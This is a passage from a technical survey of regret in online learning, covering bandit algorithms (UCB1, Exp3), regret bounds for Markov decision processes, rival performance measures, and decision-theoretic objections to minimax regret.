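Lai and Robbins also found rules that reach their limit, but the calculations were generally hard. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a much simpler algorithm, UCB1, with a guarantee at every horizon. "UCB" stands for upper confidence bound. The learner treats each machine as if it were about as good as the evidence plausibly allows:

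1. Play every machine once.
2. After $t$ plays in total, give each machine the score $\bar{x} + \sqrt{2\ln t/s}$, where $\bar{x}$ is its average reward so far and $s$ is the number of times the learner has played it.
3. Play the machine with the highest score, update the averages, and return to step 2.

Suppose that after 1,000 plays, machine A has averaged 0.6 over 800 plays and machine B has averaged 0.5 over 200. Their scores are 0.73 and 0.76, so the learner plays B despite its lower average. If B's average stays at 0.5, its score falls below A's after about 60 more plays. Optimistic mistakes correct themselves because playing an overrated machine produces the data that lower its score. A pessimistic learner could abandon a good machine after a few unlucky plays and never learn that it was good.

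The proof counts how often the learner can choose a machine whose average reward is $\Delta$ below the best. For that to happen, at least one of three things must be true:

- The best machine's observed average is too low by more than its bonus (the square root in its score).
- The worse machine's observed average is too high by more than its bonus.
- The worse machine's bonus is more than $\Delta/2$.

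Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of the first two events to $t^{-4}$ each, for any given numbers of plays. Those probabilities shrink so fast that, added over all rounds and all possible numbers of plays, they contribute less than four and a half extra plays. The third becomes impossible once the learner has played the machine $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ times. Each of these plays adds $\Delta$ to regret, so with two machines the expected regret is at most

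$$\frac{8 \ln T}{\Delta} + \Big(1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)\Delta$$

The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each machine's average reward never changes. For the machines with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, it gives the following guarantee:

| Regret with success rates 0.6 and 0.5 | $T = 10{,}000$ | $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 500 | 50,000 |
| Switching after every failure | 444 | 44,444 |
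| Exploring at random in 10% of rounds | at least 50 | at least 5,000 |
| UCB1 | at most 737 | at most 1,106 |
| Lai and Robbins's formula | 45 | 68 |

UCB1 guarantees less regret than choosing by coin toss only after about 15,500 rounds. The leading constant in its bound is about 16 times larger than Lai and Robbins's. Auer and colleagues brought the constant close to the optimum with a more complicated version, UCB2. Another variant, which adjusts its bonuses for the variance of the rewards, did much better than UCB1 in their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. These bounds all apply to expected regret, which can be low even if a few runs go very badly.

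### Exploring against an adversary

If an adversary sets the losses, past averages may not predict future losses, and the argument for UCB1 fails. Hedge works against adversaries but requires the loss of every action. The Exp3 algorithm estimates the losses the learner does not observe. Farina's *Learning in games* presents it as an extension of Hedge's weighting method.

Suppose the learner has a 0.2 probability of picking an action whose loss is 0.6. If it picks that action, it records a loss of $0.6/0.2 = 3$ for it and 0 for all the others, then updates its weights as in Hedge. The estimate of 3 is much too high, but the learner makes it only a fifth of the time and records 0 otherwise, so its estimates for this action, as for every other, are correct on average. As with Hedge, the adversary must fix the losses before the learner draws its action.

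The estimates can be very large when the probabilities are small, so Hedge's proof, which relies on losses between 0 and 1, doesn't carry over directly. A more careful analysis gives an expected regret of order $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$ against the best fixed action in expectation, with $N$ actions. This is about $\sqrt{N}$ times Hedge's bound. Most of the increase is unavoidable, because no bandit algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{TN}$ in general. Audibert and Bubeck later removed the remaining logarithm by using a different weighting rule from Hedge's.

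### Bayesian and worst-case regret

The bounds for UCB1 and Exp3 hold in each environment that meets their assumptions. To compare learners across a whole class of environments, theorists need to combine the regrets somehow. Worst-case regret is the largest expected regret in any environment in the class. Bayesian regret is instead an average, weighted by a prior distribution $\nu$ that represents how likely each environment $M$ is:

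$$\text{BayesRegret}_T = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \nu}\big[R_T(M)\big]$$

Suppose 100 environments are equally likely, and a learner has a regret of 10 in 99 of them and 1,000 in the last one. Its Bayesian regret is 19.9 and its worst-case regret is 1,000. Low Bayesian regret is therefore a weaker guarantee than low worst-case regret, and its value depends on how accurate the prior is.

The worst case also explains why some bandit bounds are logarithmic while others grow as $\sqrt{T}$. UCB1's bound of about $8\ln T/\Delta$ grows as the gap $\Delta$ between two machines shrinks. But regret also can't exceed $\Delta T$, since each of the $T$ plays adds at most $\Delta$. The two bounds are equal at $\Delta = \sqrt{8\ln T/T}$, where both are $\sqrt{8T\ln T}$. Regret is therefore logarithmic in the long run for any fixed pair of machines, but the guarantee is close to order $\sqrt{T}$ if it has to cover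 the worst gap for a given horizon.

Bubeck's *Introduction to regret analysis* considers an adversary who fixes all the losses before the game starts. By the minimax theorem, the lowest worst-case regret any learner can achieve then equals the Bayesian regret of the best learner under the hardest prior. A theorist can therefore prove a worst-case bound by designing a learner that knows the prior and showing that the same bound holds for every prior.

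Bubeck does this with Thompson's rule, now called Thompson sampling, in which the learner plays each action with the probability that it is the best one. Under full feedback, the proof tracks the learner's uncertainty about which action is best, measured by entropy. This uncertainty starts at no more than $\ln N$, and large changes in the learner's probabilities reduce it, which leads to a regret bound of $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$, twice the bound for Hedge. For random bandits, Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* showed that certain rules based on upper confidence bounds are asymptotically optimal by both Bayesian and non-Bayesian standards.

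### Optimism in a Markov decision process

In an MDP, a learner may have to take many steps before it can try a particular action in a particular state. The UCRL2 algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues extends optimism to this case. The learner knows which states and actions exist, but not the rewards or the transition probabilities. It repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the average reward of every action in every state, and the probabilities of the states it leads to.
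2. Collect all the MDPs that are plausible given these estimates. The more often the learner has tried an action in a state, the less a plausible MDP may differ from the estimates there.
3. Find the plausible MDP with the highest achievable average reward, and a policy that is nearly optimal in it.
4. Follow that policy until, for some state and action, the number of tries under this policy equals the number of all earlier tries. Then return to step 1.

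With $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $D$, Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most

$$34\, D S \sqrt{A T \ln(T/\delta)}$$

"Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning" proves that for every algorithm there is a Markov decision process with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $D$ in which the algorithm's expected regret after $T$ steps is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, provided that $S$, $A$, $D$ and $T$ are large enough.

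These bounds are far apart. With 10 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 20 and $\delta = 0.05$, the upper bound exceeds $T$ for roughly the first 12 billion steps. Regret can't exceed $T$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound guarantees nothing until then. At 12 billion steps, the lower bound is only about 73,000. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) narrowed the gap by using more precise confidence regions. Its upper bound is of order $\sqrt{D\Gamma SAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to. When $\Gamma$ is at most 2, this matches the order of the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

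### Where the diameter enters the proof

If the true MDP is among the plausible ones, the average reward predicted for the optimistic policy is at least as high as the best policy can earn in the true MDP, apart from a small calculation error. The learner's regret is therefore at most about the difference between the reward predicted for its policy and the reward it actually earns. Much of that difference comes from errors in the estimated transition probabilities, when the learner expects to reach a good state but ends up in a worse one. The reward lost to such an error depends on how much worse that state can be.

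Let $u(s)$ be the most reward that the learner expects to collect from state $s$ over some number of steps, in the optimistic calculation. The proof needs the inequality

$$\max_s u(s) - \min_s u(s) \le D$$

The value of a good state can exceed that of a bad one by at most $D$. From the bad state, the learner can reach the good one in at most $D$ steps on average and then do whatever is best from there. No step gives a reward above 1, so the learner loses at most $D$ in reward, on average, by making the trip.

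After $N$ tries of an action in a state, the error in its estimated transition probabilities is of order $\sqrt{S/N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the next try adds at most about $D\sqrt{S/N}$ to the regret. Summing $1/\sqrt{N}$ over all tries of all $SA$ state-action pairs gives a total of order $\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by $D\sqrt{S}$ gives a regret bound of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$.

The diameter appears in the proof again when the learner changes policy, because the learner may be in a state that suits the old policy but not the new one. Each change can add up to $D$ to the regret, so Step 4 of the algorithm keeps changes rare. With 10 states and 10 actions, the learner changes policy at most about 1,600 times in a million steps.

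If the MDP has a trap, the diameter is infinite and the argument gives no bound. The diameter can also overstate how hard an MDP is to learn. If a taxi driver needs 1,000 steps to reach a remote village, the diameter is at least 1,000, even if nobody ever has reason to go there. In *REGAL* (2012), Bartlett and Tewari replace the diameter with a smaller quantity called the span, the largest difference in long-run total reward between any two starting states under an optimal policy. Their bound also covers MDPs with some states that the learner can leave but never return to. But the learner must know an upper limit on the span beforehand to get the full benefit.

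*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows why that knowledge matters. In one example, a learner can get a reward of ½ per step by staying where it is, but there may be a route to a place where the reward is 1 per step. The route takes about $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average, and there is no route if $\varepsilon$ is zero. The learner doesn't know $\varepsilon$, and however long it searches without success, it can't tell whether $\varepsilon$ is zero or just very small. The paper proves that no efficient learner can have logarithmic regret in this situation without prior knowledge.

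### Starting again after every episode

The other common way to limit how much reward a mistake can lose is to return the learner to a starting state every $H$ steps. The learner then plays $T/H$ separate episodes, and the comparator is the best policy for an episode. With rewards between 0 and 1, the reward still to come in an episode is between 0 and $H$, so the values of any two states differ by at most $H$, and $H$ can replace $D$ in the proof. No state needs to be reachable from any other, because the reset gets the learner out of any trap.

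If episodes last 100 steps and the learner falls into a trap in 10 of 1,000 episodes, the traps reduce its total reward by at most 1,000 out of a possible 100,000.

| Setting | Limit on how much worse one state can be than another |
|---|---|
| Bandit | 0, because there is only one state |
| Communicating MDP | $D$ |
| MDP with a reset every $H$ steps | $H$ |
| MDP with traps and no resets | Up to the number of steps left |

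Resets are easy to arrange in a video game or simulator. In other settings, assuming resets means assuming that somebody can undo whatever the learner has done.

### What current theory covers

Jaksch and colleagues also analysed environments that change over time. If the MDP changes $\ell - 1$ times and the learner restarts UCRL2 on a suitable schedule, the regret bound grows as $\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. They discuss earlier results on MDPs with known, fixed transitions and rewards set by an adversary. In that setting, a learner can keep its regret against the best fixed policy to order $\sqrt{T}$ if the adversary doesn't react to the learner, but an adversary that does react can force linear regret.

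More recent work has refined the results for communicating MDPs. Boone studies the MDP counterpart of Lai and Robbins's limit, in which regret must grow at least as fast as some constant times $\ln T$. For rewards of 0 or 1, Boone shows that this constant is at most

$$\frac{16\, S A D^3}{\Delta^2}$$

where $A$ actions are available in each of $S$ states and $\Delta$ is a gap in long-run average reward between policies. The constant is therefore finite in every communicating MDP. Boone considers the bound improvable and expects that $D^2/\Delta$ could replace $D^3/\Delta^2$.

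In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) survey the assumptions behind regret guarantees for MDPs. Most results assume that the learner can recover from any error, either because the MDP is communicating or because the learner can be reset. Others measure regret along the learner's own path, which ignores the reward lost by entering a trap. A smaller group allows irreversible errors but gives the learner prior knowledge, such as a policy known to be safe or a list of the actions that cause disaster. Plaut and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since an untried action might lead to permanent success or permanent failure. Their own learner has neither resets nor prior knowledge of the environment, but it can ask a mentor for help.

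## Why regret won over other measures

Recht reports in *Should Have Known Better* that whenever he explains regret, somebody asks why anyone should care about it. The question is fair because theorists can judge learners in other ways, and a learner with very low regret can do badly by another measure.

### The rival measures

In 1988 Nick Littlestone proposed counting mistakes. His learner labels a sequence of examples $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ as positive or negative, and some rule $h$ in a known set $H$ labels all of them correctly. This is a case of realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. If $\hat y_t$ is the learner's label in round $t$, its mistake bound is the largest number of errors it can make on any sequence, under any rule in $H$:

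$$M = \max_{h \in H}\ \max_{x_1, x_2, \ldots} \big|\{t : \hat y_t \neq h(x_t)\}\big|$$

The Halving Algorithm's limit of 9 mistakes with 1,000 forecasters is a mistake bound. It is also a regret bound, because the correct forecaster makes no mistakes. If no forecaster has to be perfect, an adversary can keep any learner making mistakes forever, so no mistake bound exists. Regret subtracts the best forecaster's mistakes from the learner's, and this difference can still grow slowly.

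Leslie Valiant's PAC model of 1984 (for "probably approximately correct") judges only the end result. The learner studies $m$ independent examples from a fixed but unknown distribution, then commits to a rule $\hat h$. For every distribution and every true rule in $H$, it must achieve

$$\Pr\big[\text{err}(\hat h) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\text{err}(\hat h)$ is the chance of mislabelling a new example from the same distribution. A good PAC learner needs few examples, and its mistakes along the way don't count.

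Suppose a machine part fails above some unknown temperature. A learner sees 90 parts tested at random temperatures, then predicts that parts will survive up to the highest temperature any part survived. With at least 99% probability, its predictions will be right for at least 95% of future parts, if their temperatures come from the same distribution. But this problem has no mistake bound. An adversary can always pick a temperature between the highest known to be safe and the lowest known to cause failure, then declare the learner's prediction wrong. The answers still fit some threshold, so the learner can be wrong in every round.

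The competitive ratio goes back to work by Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan in 1985 on managing lists and computer memory. Here the comparator is the cheapest sequence of decisions available to somebody who knows the entire future. An algorithm has a competitive ratio of $c$ if, for some constant $b$ and every input $\sigma$,

$$\text{ALG}(\sigma) \le c \cdot \text{OPT}(\sigma) + b$$

A skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $10. Renting for nine days and buying on the tenth costs at most $19, which is 1.9 times the $10 that buying at once would have cost. In longer problems, a constant ratio allows the gap between the algorithm's cost and the best possible cost to grow without limit. If the best possible cost is $1,000, an algorithm with a ratio of 1.9 may spend $1,900.

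In some problems the learner has a trial period. After $n$ rounds of trying actions it recommends one of them, $J_n$, and its simple regret is

$$r_n = \mu^* - \mu(J_n)$$

In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) contrast two kinds of test. In a trial for a severe disease, every patient given the worse treatment suffers, so the doctor should keep ordinary, cumulative regret low. A cosmetics firm testing several formulas for a cream cares only about the one it will sell. A related measure, best-arm identification, uses the probability that the final choice $J_n$ is the best action. Bubeck and colleagues object that this treats a nearly optimal choice and a terrible one as equally wrong.

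For Markov decision processes, the PAC-MDP criterion counts the steps at which the learner's expected future reward is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best achievable from its current state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this count must be at most a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the size of the problem. Because the comparison is made from the current state, steps spent in a trap don't count if nothing the learner could do there would increase its expected future reward.

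In a bandit problem, this measure counts plays of machines that pay more than $\varepsilon$ below the best. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a gambler who settles on a machine that pays 0.59 when the best pays 0.60 makes no further errors, but accumulates a regret of 10,000 over a million plays. UCB1's regret is only logarithmic, but it never stops returning to every machine, so its count of errors above $\varepsilon$ has no limit.

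The Bayesian rival assumes a prior over the machines and discounts later rewards. Grant (2025), in *Advanced Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms*, writes its objective as

$$\max_{a_1, a_2, \ldots} \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^t X_{a_t,t}\right)$$

where $X_{a,t}$ is the reward of action $a$ in round $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. John Gittins showed in 1979 that an optimal player can calculate an index for each machine from that machine's record alone, and always play the machine with the highest index.

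An optimal player in this sense can have linear regret. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the player chooses between a machine known to pay 0.6 on average and a new machine whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The new machine's index starts at about 0.70, so the player tries it. If the first play fails, the index drops to about 0.50 and the player goes back to the old machine for good. If the new machine's true success rate is 80%, the first play fails with probability 0.2, and the player then loses an average of 0.2 per round forever. With this discount, a reward 50 rounds away counts for about half a percent of its value, so the player has little reason to keep testing the new machine.

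### Low losses or a good recommendation

Simple and cumulative regret fall together up to a point. If a learner recommends each machine with a probability equal to its share of the plays, its expected simple regret is its expected cumulative regret divided by $n$. But Bubeck and colleagues prove that a learner with very low cumulative regret cannot also have the lowest simple regret.

Suppose a learner's expected cumulative regret is at most a constant times some function $f(n)$, where the constant may depend on the machines. Take any three or more machines that pay 0 or 1, with success rates that are all different and below 1. Then, for at least one ordering of those machines,

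$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D f(n)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the best machine and the second best, and $D$ depends on the machines but not on $n$. (The theorem has to allow reordering, because a learner that always picks the first machine will sometimes be right by luck.)

The proof considers a run of bad luck in which the best machine pays nothing every time the learner tries it. The learner cannot distinguish this from a world in which that machine never pays, and in that world low regret requires trying it only a few times. A run of failures that short is not very rare. If the worst machine also pays nothing, the learner cannot tell the best from the worst, and for some ordering of the machines it fails to recommend the best one at least half the time.

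A UCB learner's cumulative regret is of order $\ln n$, so its simple regret can fall no faster than some power of $n$. Playing all machines equally often makes cumulative regret grow linearly, but simple regret falls exponentially. For three machines with success rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, 3,000 plays split equally give a cumulative regret of 300 and an expected simple regret below 0.000005.

The conflict matters less in practice than one might expect from the theorem. In simulations by Bubeck and colleagues with 20 machines, a UCB rule gave better recommendations than equal play over a moderate number of rounds, because it soon concentrated on the promising machines. By the time equal play overtakes UCB, both simple regrets may be too small for a computer to represent. Pure exploration has also kept its own measures. According to *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022), best-arm identification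 dominates pure exploration, and simple regret is the field's least understood measure.

### A guarantee without a model of the data

Researchers most often explain regret's success by saying that the guarantee doesn't depend on how the data arise. Koolen (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026*, introduces online learning to students with the example of a shirt maker. Sales data show that customers like flower prints, so the firm mass-produces them, and by the next spring hardly anyone wants one. A PAC guarantee would have been useless to the firm, because its own shirts changed the distribution. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) argues more generally that arbitrary drift and adversarial behaviour are central problems in deploying machine learning.

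In Koolen's example, the firm would need low policy regret, not just low external regret, because its customers react to what it does.

The competitive ratio needs no model of the data either, but many learning problems have no finite ratio. The red-and-blue guessing game has none, because someone who knows the future makes no mistakes. Regret avoids this problem by requiring the comparator to guess the same colour every round. In effect, theorists replaced the assumption that the world stays the same with this restriction on the comparator.

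This explains only the adversarial half of the theory. Theorists also use regret for random bandits and communicating MDPs, where they do assume a model. Robbins was already using it for random bandits in 1952. The justification is more direct in these settings because the comparator does what a fully informed player would do.

A guarantee that requires no model also requires no understanding of the subject. Recht presses this point in *Calibrated Games* (2026), a post about forecasters who assign a probability $p_t$ to an event and then see the outcome $y_t$, which is 0 or 1. He writes that he and Juan Perdomo could reduce every metric they found for forecasting skill to keeping sums of the form

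$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t, p_t)\,(y_t - p_t)$$

small for each function $f$ on some list, where $x_t$ is whatever the forecaster knows beforehand. If $f$ is always 1, the average forecast must match the average outcome.

A forecaster can pass that test with no knowledge of the weather. The forecaster predicts a 100% chance of rain whenever past forecasts add up to less than the number of rainy days so far, and 0% otherwise. The two totals then never differ by more than 1, so after 1,000 days the average forecast is within 0.1 percentage points of the actual frequency of rain, though the individual forecasts may be useless. Passing a longer list of tests takes more elaborate bookkeeping, but Recht says much the same procedure works whenever the forecaster knows the tests in advance. He concludes that passing tests this way is not the same as being able to predict the future.

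### What else a regret bound proves

In *Arbitrary Geometry* (2026), Recht says he is not sure that adversarial regret is a useful concept on its own. He defends it for its implications, such as those for generalisation bounds in machine learning, stochastic optimisation, and equilibrium in zero-sum games.

The first two depend on a technique called online-to-batch conversion. Suppose the loss $\ell(x; z)$ of a decision $x$ depends on a random example $z$, and we want a low expected loss $L(x) = \mathbb{E}_z[\ell(x; z)]$ on a fresh example. Take an online algorithm whose regret is at most $R_T$ on every sequence, and give it $T$ independent examples, one per round.

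1. The algorithm picks $x_t$ before it sees $z_t$, so the two are independent, and its expected loss in round $t$ is $\mathbb{E}[L(x_t)]$.
2. Any comparator $u$ chosen without looking at the examples has an expected total loss of $T \cdot L(u)$. The regret bound therefore gives $\sum_t \mathbb{E}[L(x_t)] - T \cdot L(u) \le R_T$.
3. The learner outputs the average of its decisions, $\bar x = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t$. If the loss is convex, $L(\bar x)$ is at most the average of the $L(x_t)$.

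Dividing by $T$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\bar x)] - L(u) \le \frac{R_T}{T}$$

Gradient descent with $D = G = 1$ has a regret of at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, so its average decision has an expected loss within 0.01 of the best fixed decision. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the excess is greater than 0.1 is then at most 10%, which is a guarantee of the PAC kind. *Fully Unconstrained Online Learning* (2024) describes the analysis of stochastic gradient descent as perhaps the most famous use of low-regret algorithms. (Variants of this method train neural networks, but the argument above needs convex losses, which neural networks don't have.)

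The conversion depends on independent examples, though the statistician Cosma Shalizi's reading list *Low-Regret Learning* (2012) includes an extension by Agarwal and Duchi to data in which the dependence between distant examples fades quickly enough. No general conversion exists in the other direction. In the temperature problem, an adversary can pick a temperature in the uncertain range each round and decide the answer by coin toss. Every learner is then wrong half the time on average, while the right threshold makes no mistakes. Regret therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds, even though a PAC learner solves the same problem with 90 examples.

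The result about games concerns two players who repeat a zero-sum game. In round $t$, the row player mixes its actions in proportions $p_t$, the column player uses $q_t$, and the row player loses $p_t^\top A q_t$ to the column player, where the entries of the matrix $A$ lie between 0 and 1. Let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be the players' average mixtures over $T$ rounds, and $v$ the row player's average loss. If neither player's regret exceeds $R_T$, then

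$$\max_q \bar p^\top A q - \frac{R_T}{T} \;\le\; v \;\le\; \min_p p^\top A \bar q + \frac{R_T}{T}$$

The right-hand inequality is just the row player's regret bound, because a fixed mixture $p$ would have lost $p^\top A \bar q$ per round against the moves that the column player actually made. The left-hand inequality is the column player's bound. Together they give

$$\max_q \bar p^\top A q \le \min_p p^\top A \bar q + \frac{2R_T}{T}$$

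So the most $\bar p$ can lose to any opponent is barely more than the least anyone can lose against $\bar q$. Neither player could gain more than $2R_T/T$ by switching from these averages to another strategy, so the averages form an approximate Nash equilibrium. For two Hedge players in rock-paper-scissors, with a regret of at most 75 each over 10,000 rounds, that limit is 0.015 per round. Letting $T$ grow proves the minimax theorem. Ariel Procaccia teaches this proof in the Harvard course for which Zhao and de Raaij wrote the lecture notes.

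Only the averages have to approach equilibrium, and the mixtures that the players use from round to round may keep cycling. External regret is still the right notion here, although the players react to each other, which would normally be a reason to prefer policy regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi observe that an equilibrium, like external regret, is defined by what a player could gain if the opponent did not react. Recht notes that modern poker bots build on this convergence result.

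*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* explains that in games that are not zero-sum, low-regret play leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker outcome in which no player would gain by committing beforehand to one fixed action. An opponent who knows that a learner only controls external regret can sometimes exploit that learner. Keeping swap regret low prevents this. Swap regret is a stricter measure of how much the learner would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Blum and Mansour found a way to convert any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret, so algorithms designed for the simpler measure are still useful here.

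One long-standing and well-documented reason for studying regret bounds is that they lead to other theorems. Freund and Schapire's paper on Hedge already included an application to boosting, a method of combining many weak classifiers into a strong one.

### Lower bounds and textbooks

Regret bounds also come with lower bounds that nearly match them. Researchers can see how much room for improvement is left, and a paper that removes a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ clearly improves on the last one. This plausibly attracted theorists to regret, but that is an inference from the kind of papers they write, and rival measures have lower bounds too. No deterministic rule for the skier has a ratio below 1.9. For simple regret with $K$ machines, Bubeck and colleagues give a worst-case lower bound of $\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{K/n}$, and equal play matches it up to a constant and a factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$.

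There is better evidence that textbooks helped make regret the default. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's 2012 survey lists three basic bandit models: stochastic, adversarial and Markovian. It leaves out the Markovian model, to which the Gittins index belongs, because analysing it takes very different techniques. In his lecture notes *Bandit theory, part I* (2016), Bubeck says the survey "completely omitted the Bayesian model" because he and Cesa-Bianchi had little to add to existing sources. Neither reason is an argument that regret is the better measure. The 2018 draft of Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* covers pure exploration in chapter 33 and the Gittins index in chapter 34.

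The preference for regret began before these books, since Lai and Robbins published their regret bound in 1985, but the books may well have strengthened it. In course slides, Mertikopoulos calls regret the most widely used performance measure in online learning, and researchers routinely apply it to new questions. For example, in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026), Mohri, Sanford and colleagues ask when a model trained to predict an opponent's next action will produce decisions with low adversarial regret.

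Other fields that study bandit problems made a different choice. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that Markovian bandits are a standard model in operations research and economics. In those fields the player usually knows the transition probabilities, so the difficulty lies in computing the best policy, and researchers have less need to measure the reward lost through ignorance. In machine learning, the preference for regret has affected the vocabulary. Shalizi complains in *Low-Regret Learning* that "on-line learning" has come to mean low-regret learning, although an algorithm that learns one example at a time could just as well be designed for low expected loss, as older methods of stochastic optimisation were.

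## Objections from decision theory

Savage proposed minimising regret as a rule for single decisions made without probabilities. Decision theorists soon pointed out that an agent following the rule can change its choice when it is offered another option, even one it would never take. A later objection is that, in repeated decisions, external regret ignores how the environment would have reacted to other actions.

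### Minimax regret and maximin

Suppose an agent must choose an option without knowing which of several states the world is in. Let $w(a, s)$ be the payoff of option $a$ in state $s$. Under the maximin rule, which Abraham Wald favoured, the agent takes the option whose worst payoff is highest. Under Savage's minimax regret rule, it takes the option whose largest possible regret is smallest:

$$\min_a \max_s \Big[\max_{a'} w(a', s) - w(a, s)\Big]$$

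*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) compares an option that pays 0 in one state and 20 in the other with an option that pays 1 and 10. A maximin agent takes the second option because its worst payoff is 1 rather than 0. A minimax-regret agent takes the first because it falls short of the best available payoff by at most 1, while the second can fall short by 10. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases. They agree, for example, when the best available payoff is the same in every state, because regret is then a constant minus the payoff.

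Savage called the maximin rule "ultra-pessimistic" and complained that it could make evidence useless. Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* gives an example with a standard treatment whose cure rate is known and a new one whose cure rate is not. If the standard treatment cures half of all patients, any rule that sometimes adopts the new treatment will cure fewer than half on average when the new one is worse. A maximin planner therefore keeps the standard treatment even if the new one cures all 100 patients in a trial. A minimax-regret planner also counts the cures lost by rejecting a better treatment. If every cure rate is possible, that planner does roughly what most people would do and adopts whichever treatment has the better record.

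### Chernoff's objection

In 1954 Herman Chernoff objected that the minimax-regret choice depends on the menu. In this example, the agent first chooses between $a$ and $b$, and then a third option becomes available:

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Largest regret, menu of $a$ and $b$ | Largest regret, menu of $a$, $b$ and $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 6 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| $b$ | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
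| $c$ | −2 | 9 | | 8 |

The agent picks $a$ from the smaller menu and $b$ from the larger one. It doesn't pick $c$, but adding $c$ raises the best payoff in state 2 from 4 to 9, which increases $a$'s regret there by 5.

The problem remains when the agent can randomise. From the smaller menu, it would play $a$ with probability 0.6 and $b$ with probability 0.4. If the added option pays −4 and 5 instead, the agent never plays it, but the probabilities of $a$ and $b$ shift to 0.5 each. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that no single preference ranking can represent choices like these.

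The arithmetic is not in dispute, but the objection also assumes that an option a rational agent would reject should not affect its choice among the others. This is the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, quotes Chernoff's entire argument for the axiom, which is that Chernoff feels a reasonable criterion should satisfy it. Manski disagrees. A farmer choosing between corn, soy and leaving the land fallow wants a good choice from those three, and has no reason to care what the same rule would recommend for a different list. Chernoff also never showed that minimax-regret decisions lead to worse outcomes.

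This reply works best when nobody controls which options are on the list. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that adding a single suitable option can make any decision with the lowest cost in at least one scenario the minimax-regret choice. A consultant who wanted $b$ could get it chosen by adding $c$. Such manipulation is limited because the new option must be strictly the best in some state. *Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that adding a dominated option can't change a minimax-regret choice. An option with payoffs of −2 and 3 would have had no effect in the example.

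### What the axioms require

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied rules for such decisions by listing properties that one might want them to have. The study first appeared as a memorandum of the RAND Corporation and then, in 1954, as a book chapter. Puppe and Schlag restate the axioms, and these are the ones that matter here:

| Axiom | Requirement | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
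| Ordering | The rule ranks all options on a menu consistently | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | The names of options and states make no difference | Yes | Yes |
| Domination | An option that pays more in every state ranks higher | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | A ranking that holds along a series of payoff tables holds in the limit | Yes | Yes |
| Column duplication | Listing the same state twice makes no difference | Yes | Yes |
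| Convexity | A coin toss between two equally good options is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes |
| Row adjunction | A new option does not change the ranking of the old ones | Yes | No |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every payoff in one state makes no difference | No | Yes |

Row adjunction is Chernoff's requirement. Milnor proved that maximin is the only rule that satisfies it together with the first six axioms. Since maximin violates column linearity, no rule satisfies all eight axioms. Minimax regret satisfies column linearity and a weaker version of row adjunction, which applies only to new options that are not the unique best in any state.

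Maximin's violation of column linearity is also odd. In the example, $a$ and $b$ each have a worst payoff of 0, so a maximin agent is indifferent between them. If the agent will receive a bonus of 10 in state 1 whatever it chooses, the worst payoff of $b$ rises to 4 while that of $a$ remains 0, so the agent strictly prefers $b$. A bonus in state 2 would make it prefer $a$. Neither bonus changes the regret of $a$ or $b$. Puppe and Schlag nevertheless find column linearity unintuitive, and replace it with the standard independence axiom, under which an agent's ranking may not change just because it might not get to choose.

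An agent that assigns probabilities to the states and maximises expected payoff satisfies both row adjunction and column linearity, but it violates symmetry if its probabilities are unequal. If they are equal, it violates column duplication, because splitting "rain" into "light rain" and "heavy rain" would raise the probability it assigns to rain.

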